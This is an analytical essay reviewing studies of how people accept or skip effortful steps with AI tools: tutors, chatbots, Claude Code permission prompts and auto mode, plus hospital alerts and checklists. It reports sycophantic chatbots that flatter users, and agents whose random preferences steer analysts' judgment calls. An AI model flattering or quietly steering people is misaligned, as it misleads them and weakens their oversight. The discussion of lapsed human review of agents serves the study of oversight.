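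According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students who used the open chatbot did not think it had made them learn less, though it had. Users of the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the test, although they hadn't. These students seem to have judged their learning by how well practice was going, as did the students who only reread their passage.

The trial suggests that protective designs don't always feel worse. The guarded tutor withheld answers that the open chatbot gave freely, yet its users still overestimated their results. It may have felt good because its hints helped them solve more than twice as many problems as students working alone. The surveys covered students' learning, not which version they would rather use, and a student with homework due soon might still pick the one that gives answers.

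### Reflection before hints

*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence closer to the usual complaint about friction. It describes two trials in an online programming course in the University of Michigan's data science master's program. Students stuck on an assignment could click a button to get an AI-written hint about the mistake in their code. Some also saw a reflection prompt that asked, for example, what steps the problem required and where they were stuck. Students rated each hint as helpful or unhelpful.

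In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned students to receive a prompt before the hint, after it, or not at all. Only 33 of the 74 students in the course completed an interaction with the system. Students rated 54% of hints as helpful when a prompt came first and 61% when there was no prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .80). The share of problems they solved on their next attempt was similar across the groups: 23% with a prompt first, 19% with a prompt afterwards and 22% without one.

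The system let students leave the prompts blank, and many did. They wrote something in 18 of the 48 cases where the prompt came after the hint, and in roughly two thirds of cases where it came before. Of the 18 responses after a hint, 11 just commented on the hint, as in "hint was not relevant". Most students saw no reason to reflect once they had the hint. A prompt has more influence before the AI's answer because the student still wants that answer.

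In the second trial, with 64 active students, everyone saw a prompt before each hint. The open prompt asked what the bug might be. The directed prompt also asked how the bug affected the program and how the student might fix it. Students with the directed prompt suggested a way forward more often (p = .002) but rated the hints as less helpful (p = .017). Success on the next attempt did not differ significantly (p = .77).

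Choi and colleagues see a basic tension here between satisfying students and getting them to think. Their results support this only weakly. The directed prompt asked for a fix and the open one didn't, so it is hardly surprising that more students proposed one. The result for satisfaction is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treated 381 ratings from 64 students as if they were 381 separate people. Some students rate most hints as helpful and others rate few that way. The usual correction divides the test statistic by

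1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of ratings per student, here about 6, and r is the correlation between ratings by the same student. If r were only 0.1, the statistic would fall from 5.71 to about 3.8, just short of the 3.84 it needs to be significant.

Students rated the hints, not the prompts, and a hint is less useful to someone who has already worked out what is wrong. One student called a hint correct but unhelpful because "I already realized that". This student was in the group that saw prompts after hints, so the remark shows only that a hint can repeat what a student already knows. Such repetition may have been more common in the second trial, because the system passed students' reflections to the AI to help it write the hint. A student who had just described a possible fix might get the same idea back.

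On this reading, the lower ratings are a side effect of the prompt working as intended and don't imply that students resent it. A study could distinguish the two explanations by asking students to rate the hint and the prompt separately, and by having the AI skip whatever the student had already said. Neither trial included a later test without hints, so nobody knows whether the better reflections led to better learning, as they would if the prompts were a desirable difficulty.

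### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens when people lose AI help they have just been using. In three trials, they recruited 1,222 US adults online for sessions of about 15 minutes. One group worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning, and the group worked on three more problems alone. The control group did the same problems without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

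| Trial and task | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions, including a few for failing an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and six of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. The second trial fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipping could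 be due to chance (p = .24).

There is therefore good evidence that a few minutes of AI help lowers performance straight afterwards, but the evidence that it makes people give up is mixed. Part of the drop in performance is probably due to missed practice. The control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems with corrections, and many in the AI group had not. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, as there was no penalty for skipping.

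How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. But the way people used the AI may not be what caused these differences. People who didn't use it had the same task as the control group but did much better, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who asked for hints.

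Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. They didn't test this. If they are right, a required step will annoy people more if it is added after months of one-click answers than if it is there from the first day. A study could test this by giving one group of new employees the step from the start and another group the step after three months.

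All three trials tested people immediately, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. Longer-term evidence is less direct. FutureEd describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, in which students' success on word problems in supervised math exams fell after ChatGPT's release from about 67% (calculated from the reported drop in the odds) to about 60%. Success on graphing problems, which were harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall. The researchers could not observe whether students used AI, but a general decline in math skills should have affected both kinds of problem.

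### From learners to people who decide cases

People probably make the same misjudgment about AI tools that help them make decisions. They rate a method by how smoothly the work is going, and an interface that requires them to give a first answer makes the work less smooth whether or not it improves the result. A rating taken minutes after the effort is therefore weak evidence of benefit, even when it is favorable, as the guarded tutor's users showed.

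The payoff is less likely to carry over. A student who struggles with a problem today is repaid in next week's exam. Somebody who decides a single insurance claim gets no such return unless the step improves that decision or makes later ones better. The inequality for when a check is worthwhile can include this by adding a term, L, for what the practice is worth in future cases:

p × q × S + L > c

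p × q × S is still the average loss that a check prevents, and c is the cost of the check. L may be the largest term for a surgeon in training, but it is close to zero for a temporary worker in the last week of a contract.

In the invented insurance office, an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes and the extra step takes two, but this time the AI is wrong on only 2% of claims. The trainee catches 60% of errors when looking and already examines 20% of claims unprompted. The step therefore saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 60 × 0.8 = 0.58 minutes per claim, for a net loss of 1.42 minutes, or about 285 minutes over 200 claims. If this practice raises the trainee's catch rate to 90%, each later claim the trainee examines saves an extra 0.02 × 0.3 × 60 = 0.36 minutes, which makes up the lost time after about 790 such claims. If the AI's error rate were half as high, it would take about 1,900. The training is worthwhile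 for someone who will stay for years, but not for someone who leaves in a month.

The weakest assumption in this example is that claims assessors learn anything from the step. The learning experiments used tasks designed for practice, with many similar items and usually a correct answer at the end. Assessors may wait months to find out that a decision was wrong, or never find out, so they could repeat the step many times without improving.

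This also limits how far employers can copy the physics instructor's talk. The instructor could honestly tell students that they were learning more than they felt they were, because a randomized experiment had shown this in the same kind of class. An employer who tells staff that a tedious step is improving their decisions needs similar evidence for that step and that task.

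## Free choices and usage records: what people do when effort is optional

Employers can require a step that staff dislike, but many people who use AI tools can pick an easier tool or turn the step off. Evidence about what they choose comes from experiments and usage records. In experiments, people try several designs and choose one, usually with little at stake. Companies and researchers use usage records to count what people approve, refuse or skip during real work. These records cover far more people over far longer periods, but they rarely show why someone skipped a check or whether skipping it did any harm.

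### Choosing between agreeable and challenging AI

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 US adults choose between three chatbots. Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with all three in random order. The agreeable chatbot supported the person's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the person's views and offered counterarguments. All three used the same AI model and had the same instructions about tone. Participants knew them only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

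The agreeable chatbot won with 54.6% of the choices, or 273 people, where a third would be expected if nobody had a preference. The paper's text does not break down the rest, but its test statistic does. That statistic adds up how far each count is from an even split of 166.7:

χ² = Σ (count − 166.7)² / 166.7 = 103.35

This value is only possible if, of the other 227 people, 125 chose one chatbot and 102 chose the other. The statistic doesn't show which chatbot more people chose, so a non-negligible minority, either 20% or 25%, chose the challenging one.

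People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

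Ease of conversation fits the effort account, but feeling understood is different from saving effort. Someone who enjoys hard thinking might still not want to argue with a machine about their marriage. Personal advice has no answer key, so the experiment did not measure performance and cannot show that performance and preference diverge. The study also ended once participants had chosen, so they did not experience the consequences of their choice.

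A longer experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing what people will tolerate. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the other two. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though few of them would be likely to attribute this to the chatbot.

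Yet people did not abandon the challenging chatbot. About 84% of those given a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions, though a $10 bonus for finishing probably helped. Many who kept using the challenging version would presumably have picked the agreeable one if offered it, so people can tolerate a design they would not choose.

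### Misreported reasons

People may not give reliable reasons for choosing the easier option. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied 50 people who regularly handle email at work. They wrote 16 situations in which a project manager has to answer an email, covering every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, the reply would take much effort, the sender was important, and the request was routine. From each of 15 pairs of situations, participants chose the one where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. They then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered to them.

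Effort predicted the choices well. Its correlation with how strongly people preferred AI help was 0.60, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. But people ranked urgency as most important, with an average rank of 2.06 (1 is most important). When they looked back on their choices, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort.

People ranked effort almost level with urgency, at 2.18 on average, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. People's main mistake was to think urgency influenced their choices when it did not. The mistake also made little practical difference. A formula based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a formula based on the choices themselves and 58.9% for one that gave all four features equal weight.

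The researchers suggest two reasons for the mistake. Wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking, and urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful. But the deadlines in the study were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by leaving an urgent email unanswered, and urgency might well have mattered if the deadlines had been real. An average effect of zero also doesn't prove that urgency was irrelevant, because it may have made people want help with routine emails and avoid it with unfamiliar ones. The results lean that way, but not significantly.

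Even with these doubts, the study suggests that exit surveys can mislead. Suppose users tell a company they turned off a checking step because they were short of time. The company makes the step twice as fast but leaves the thinking as hard as before, and nobody turns it back on. Lack of time may not have been the users' main reason, even though they sincerely believed it was.

### What users of a coding tool approve

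The most detailed public records of people skipping optional effort come from Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent writes and runs software. By default, the tool used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures behind that decision. Some cover shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files. Others cover bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts altogether.

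| What Anthropic counted | Figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% | most requests are probably safe |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | a rejection may only ask for a small change |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% | some rules cover only harmless commands |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | one click counts as much as daily use |
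| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% | a few heavy users may account for many sessions |

The 97% approval rate has attracted the most attention but is the least informative figure. Two users could each get 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One reads everything and refuses nine of the dangerous requests, along with 21 harmless ones that aren't what she wanted. The other refuses 30 requests roughly at random and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, and telling them apart requires a separate count of how many requests deserved a refusal.

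An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. An increase from 93% to 97% could result from fatigue, but also from a better agent that makes fewer bad requests or from an influx of users with simpler projects.

The rules that users write are stronger evidence, because writing one takes deliberate action. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole programming languages to run, which is nearly the same in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, many users had set up rules that skip the most important prompts.

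A plan describes how the agent intends to carry out a whole task, and users rejected plans at 13 times the rate of single requests. They were evidently not accepting everything the tool showed them. But the comparison is not a clean measure of care, because there are many more reasons to reject a plan. A user may prefer another approach or have forgotten to mention a requirement, while a request to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with.

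The inequality for when a check is worthwhile explains much of the gap. Assume that a plan takes two minutes to read, and that each plan the user rejects would otherwise have wasted 20 minutes. Reading then saves an average of 0.39 × 20 = 7.8 minutes per plan, nearly four times what it costs. Now assume that one permission request in 1,000 would do damage, and that 15 seconds of careful reading would catch the danger half the time. Reading is worthwhile only if the average damage exceeds

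15 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 30,000 seconds

or a little over eight hours of work. For a hobby project with a backup copy, it probably doesn't. For a company's live customer database, it easily could.

The prompts also take considerable time in total. According to Anthropic, developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. At 15 seconds each, 100 of them would take 25 minutes. People who read plans but approve individual commands with little scrutiny may therefore be dividing their effort sensibly, at least when they would bear the damage themselves.

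### The planted command

To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about.

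Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was introducing blocked 89% of the same commands.

This test answers the main objection to the 97% figure, because the right response was always to refuse. It also suggests that fatigue is a smaller part of the problem than the company's account implies. If about 17% refused early in a session, about 83% approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts.

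The decline within sessions fits a growing habit of clicking, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the planted command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly may get through more prompts than people who read, so the late group may have included more careless testers. Differences between testers could then explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

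The testers also had unusually little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment that the vendor had set up for the study and would lose nothing themselves if a folder was deleted. In terms of the inequality, S was close to zero, so approving without reading was the best policy for them. Developers working on their own code would probably refuse more often. Being watched should have had the opposite effect, since people tend to take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them. These two effects seem unlikely to cancel out exactly, so the 13.6% should not be read as the share of dangerous commands that real users catch.

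Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was justifying a change to its own product, one that also lets the agent work longer without stopping. It chose which figures to publish, and outsiders cannot recalculate them from the article. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage data. A similar arrangement for approval records would settle some of these questions.

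In the August article, Anthropic concludes that the automated check matched or outperformed manual review, but the manual reviewers mostly clicked "yes". Anthropic conceded in the earlier post that for somebody who approves every action carefully, the automated check is "arguably a regression", and the August article still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The test is therefore good evidence against using frequent, uniform yes-or-no prompts to preserve human judgment, but not evidence that people are incapable of overseeing an agent.

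### Lapsed care or a better use of attention

If users have stopped reading prompts, they may have stopped supervising, or they may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues for the second view. It groups Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
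| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and the point where it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

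The figures support this account less strongly than they appear to, though it plausibly describes how a skilled person supervises anyone. A head chef, for example, doesn't approve each cut.

The study's experienced users are unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. These people may have approved automatically from their first week. The published curves also don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt.

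The rise in interruptions may be partly mechanical too. Someone who gets permission prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has turned them off can only interrupt. If a turn contains five prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, each independently of the others, the user refuses at least once in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% would not make up for losing those refusals. The five prompts are an assumption, and many refusals may concern trivial matters, but the example shows why more interruptions need not mean more supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave over 90% of the agent's turns uninterrupted.

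People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had its AI sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the largest category was supplying missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. According to a footnote in the study, experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and part of the shift may come from the product's default settings, which start everyone with manual approval.

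Independent records support the idea that people supervise by reacting to results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. An AI model classified the turns, so these shares are approximate, and developers who publish their logs may be more engaged than most.

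Pushing back works best on problems users can see. They will complain about a button that doesn't respond, but a security hole causes no trouble until somebody exploits it. Baumann and colleagues looked at sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code they wrote together with the agent. Users also kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The researchers note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities make less scrutiny more likely, although the projects people hand over completely may also differ from the others.

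The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months of the data.

Checks by a second person are also often missing. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes written by AI agents and accepted into established public software projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer apart from the author. The sample is small, and the person who directed the agent may have read the code without leaving a record. Even so, a second reader is most useful for catching flaws the first had no reason to notice.

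Supervisors may not give important decisions the attention they save on small steps. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The work included choices with more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor. The analysts chose the favored option 86% of the time. If the agent's preference had made no difference, they would have chosen it about half the time at most.

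Following advice between two reasonable options isn't overreliance, and an analyst with no strong view loses nothing by doing so. But experts supposedly keep these decisions for themselves when they delegate the rest, and the agent's random preference determined a large share of them. This is hard to reconcile with users rejecting 39% of plans, unless people mostly reject plans that conflict with something they already wanted and accept the agent's suggestion where they had no opinion. That would be a reasonable way to work, but the agent would gradually come to decide everything the user hasn't thought about.

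People can't read everything their agents produce, so they have to choose what to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all of their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools that help them monitor the agents' work.

Anthropic's own data suggest that human involvement doesn't automatically go to the hardest work. Among businesses and developers who connect to its models directly, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Some decline is unavoidable, because approving each step is less practical when there are hundreds of steps. But mistakes in complex tasks are also likely to be the hardest to spot later.

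The records suggest that users have moved their effort from approving actions to judging results. That is probably an improvement for ordinary bugs, but it is a lapse when harm is irreversible or invisible, because checking the result comes too late or reveals nothing wrong. Results are also easier to judge in software, where people can run a program to see whether it works. The same habit would be riskier for a lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract, since a contract can't be tested that way.

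### Study modes with an off switch

Unlike permission prompts, which were on by default, study modes for students usually have to be turned on. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, which students select from a menu. It asks questions, gives hints and prompts students to reflect instead of simply giving them the solution. If a student asks for the answer outright, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. Students can turn it on or off at any time during a conversation, so the answers remain easy to get (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025). eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Study Mode Could Help Students Actually Learn* predicted that some would switch it off once they got tired of the guidance and just wanted to finish their homework.

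OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how many students turn on study mode, how long they leave it on, or how often they leave it partway through a problem. The Turkish school trial doesn't show what students would choose, because they could not switch between the guarded tutor and the open chatbot. A study mode that students can turn off can protect only those who leave it on, and they may be the students who would have worked the problem out anyway.

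Low usage of a study mode would not prove that students dislike thinking. Many people never open a menu, whatever is in it, and others may try the mode and turn it off because it teaches badly. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* describes a calculus session that produced the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose and did not respond to what the reviewer understood.

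OpenAI could separate these reasons fairly easily by turning the mode on by default for a random half of students who say they are doing homework, leaving it off for the rest, and letting everyone change the setting. If most students in both groups kept the setting they started with, inertia would explain more than effort aversion does. If those who started with the mode on turned it off mainly in the hour before a deadline, time pressure would be the better explanation, and usage records would support it without relying on students' own explanations.

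## Observation of organizations: workarounds and rubber-stamping

When an employer makes a step compulsory, staff can't turn it off, but those who dislike it can still avoid most of the effort. They may find a workaround, a way to get the work done without the step. Or they may rubber-stamp, completing a required review without examining the matter. Researchers and journalists have documented both by watching people at work, interviewing them and reading computer logs. This evidence comes from people doing their real jobs, but few of the studies are experiments, so causes are harder to establish.

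Hospitals have the best-measured history of workarounds and rubber-stamping, because they required staff to respond to computer warnings long before chatbots existed. Most of these warning systems apply fixed rules rather than AI, but the people who review their output work under much the same conditions as people who review an AI's.

### Why reviewers stop examining cases

In a hypothetical benefits office, a computer proposes a decision on every claim and a clerk has to approve or change it. The clerk has 200 claims to finish in an eight-hour day, which allows 2.4 minutes for each, but reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so even a conscientious clerk will leave most files unread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls case-by-case approval the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

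The computer's errors are also rare. If it is wrong on 1% of claims, two of the day's 200 claims contain errors, and carefully reading the other 198 would change nothing. Under the earlier inequality for when a check is worthwhile, it may be sensible for a clerk who doesn't bear the loss from an error to skip most checks.

Time targets add to the pressure. Managers find it easier to set targets for speed than for accuracy, because software counts finished cases automatically, while someone has to investigate whether a decision was right. Approving takes one click, but changing a decision may require a written reason and a supervisor's signature, and a correction benefits the claimant without bringing the clerk any reward.

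Blame tends to fall on whoever departs from the system. A clerk who approves a wrong decision can point to the computer, but a clerk who overrules a right one made the mistake alone. Let r be the probability, in the clerk's view, that the computer is wrong, F the blame for following a wrong decision, and D the blame for overruling a right one. Overruling is safer for the clerk only when

r × F > (1 − r) × D

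If D is four times F, r has to exceed 80%. A clerk who is 70% sure that the computer is wrong would therefore be safer approving its decision. The formula leaves out clerks' consciences, but it explains why telling staff to use their judgment may change little. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, effective oversight depends partly on whether the institution is willing to accept the downsides of an override.

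### Medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and keep the prescription as written.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts, and the records contained no reason for 37.7%.

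*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked a sample of overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so a high override rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Doctors commonly overrode alerts because they planned to monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before.

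The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In studies that rated allergy alerts separately, it was at least 83%. For kidney alerts, it ranged from 12% to 87.5% in the review's own table. Two of the studies show that an override rate is not very informative by itself. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 alerts about drug combinations in US primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 4,120 kidney alerts. The last column of the table is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not consider appropriate.

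| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug combinations | 60% | 68.2% | 19% |
| Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |

The override rates differ by less than a third, but doctors wrongly dismissed kidney alerts almost three times as often. The figures in the last column are accurate only if the sampled overrides were typical. In the study of drug combinations, the sampled overrides came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, so even they were right about two thirds of the time.

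In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who got more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. This fits alert fatigue, in which frequent alerts wear people down, but prescribers with many alerts may also have had more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

Reviewers within each study agreed closely on which overrides were appropriate, but reviewers in different studies did not always agree. For drug-combination alerts in intensive care, reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study and 82% appropriate in another. Different criteria probably explain part of that gap. The harm from inappropriate overrides is better established. Five of the 23 studies examined harmful drug effects, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding an increase after inappropriate overrides.

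Logs can overstate how often physicians comply with alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### The alert that doctors could hardly bypass

If doctors dismiss important warnings, a hospital could make the warnings harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in Philadelphia with an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the hospitals' standard practice or a nearly "hard stop" alert, which clinicians could not simply click away.

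The alert worked very well by the trial's main measure. Clinicians dropped the order in 57.2% of cases with the hard stop (111 of 194) and in 13.5% with standard practice (20 of 148). But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because treatment had been delayed for four patients who needed one of the drugs. According to Penn Medicine, none of them was harmed.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 hard stops would have succeeded anyway, so the stricter alert changed roughly 85 orders. That is one known delay for about every 21 changed orders. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, which cannot be determined from the number of changed orders. The measure was also generous, because a hard stop counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

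The warning was right about the combination in general but wrong for some patients who needed immediate treatment. Doctors normally handle such exceptions by overriding the warning. A hospital that removes this option needs either an alert that is almost never wrong or another quick way to get an exception.

### Bar codes on doorjambs

Nurses in many hospitals have to scan the bar codes on the patient's wristband and the medication before giving a drug, so that a computer can check that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five US hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, analyzed possible failures and examined logs.

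They found 15 kinds of workaround, which they sorted into three groups.

| Group | Kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | 7 | giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | 1 | recording a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it |
| Adding an unauthorized step | 7 | scanning a copy of the wristband's bar code kept somewhere else |

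Staff had stuck copies of patients' bar codes to doorjambs, supply rooms, clipboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses wore several on a sleeve. A nurse could then scan a copy without going near the patient's bed, and might give the drug to the wrong patient.

Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 causes of the workarounds, and few suggest laziness. Wristbands were missing, soaked or chewed. Labels were torn, batteries failed, and some medications had no bar code. Computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses scanned the drugs in the hallway or took the scanner inside, where they couldn't see an alarm on the cart. Some nurses didn't want to wake a sleeping patient. Scanning takes little thought, so these workarounds are weak evidence that people avoid mental effort. They are much more consistent with nurses trying to save time, and sometimes the required step was impossible.

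One of the omissions does resemble overreliance. Nurses were supposed to compare the medication label with the patient's record before scanning, but some skipped this check and relied on the scanner's alarm.

Logs from four of the hospitals for December 2005 show that nurses recorded 10.3% of medications without a confirming scan and overrode the patient check in 4.2% of cases. These figures exclude the most worrying workaround, scanning a copy of the patient's bar code on the doorjamb, because the system logs it as a normal scan. Skipping the wristband is logged as an override, so a manager who punished overrides might lead more nurses to scan copies, even as the logs appeared to improve.

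The problem has persisted with newer equipment. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 medications and saw them depart from policy in more than half of the observations. A 2025 review of hospital studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete records could easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

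### Ontario's surgical checklist

Checklists require more attention than scanners do. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anesthesia, before the first incision and before leaving the operating room. For example, team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient's identity and the planned procedure. In an early study at eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they introduced the checklist.

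Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared over 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

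Yet in the first half of 2013, nearly all of 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the likely explanation was that the checklist "was not actually used". The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* reports that he pointed to observers in the United Kingdom, who found 55% compliance before surgery and 9% after it, and to a Dutch study that found full compliance in only 39% of operations. He also thought three months was too short to see an effect.

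Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that hardly anyone had considered that the checklist itself might do little. Halving deaths would be more than all the items on the list could achieve together, and Canadian hospitals had already required many of those items for years. The early studies were also before-and-after comparisons, which tend to exaggerate benefits. Teams often skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that includes only operations with a completed checklist leaves out many of the patients most likely to die.

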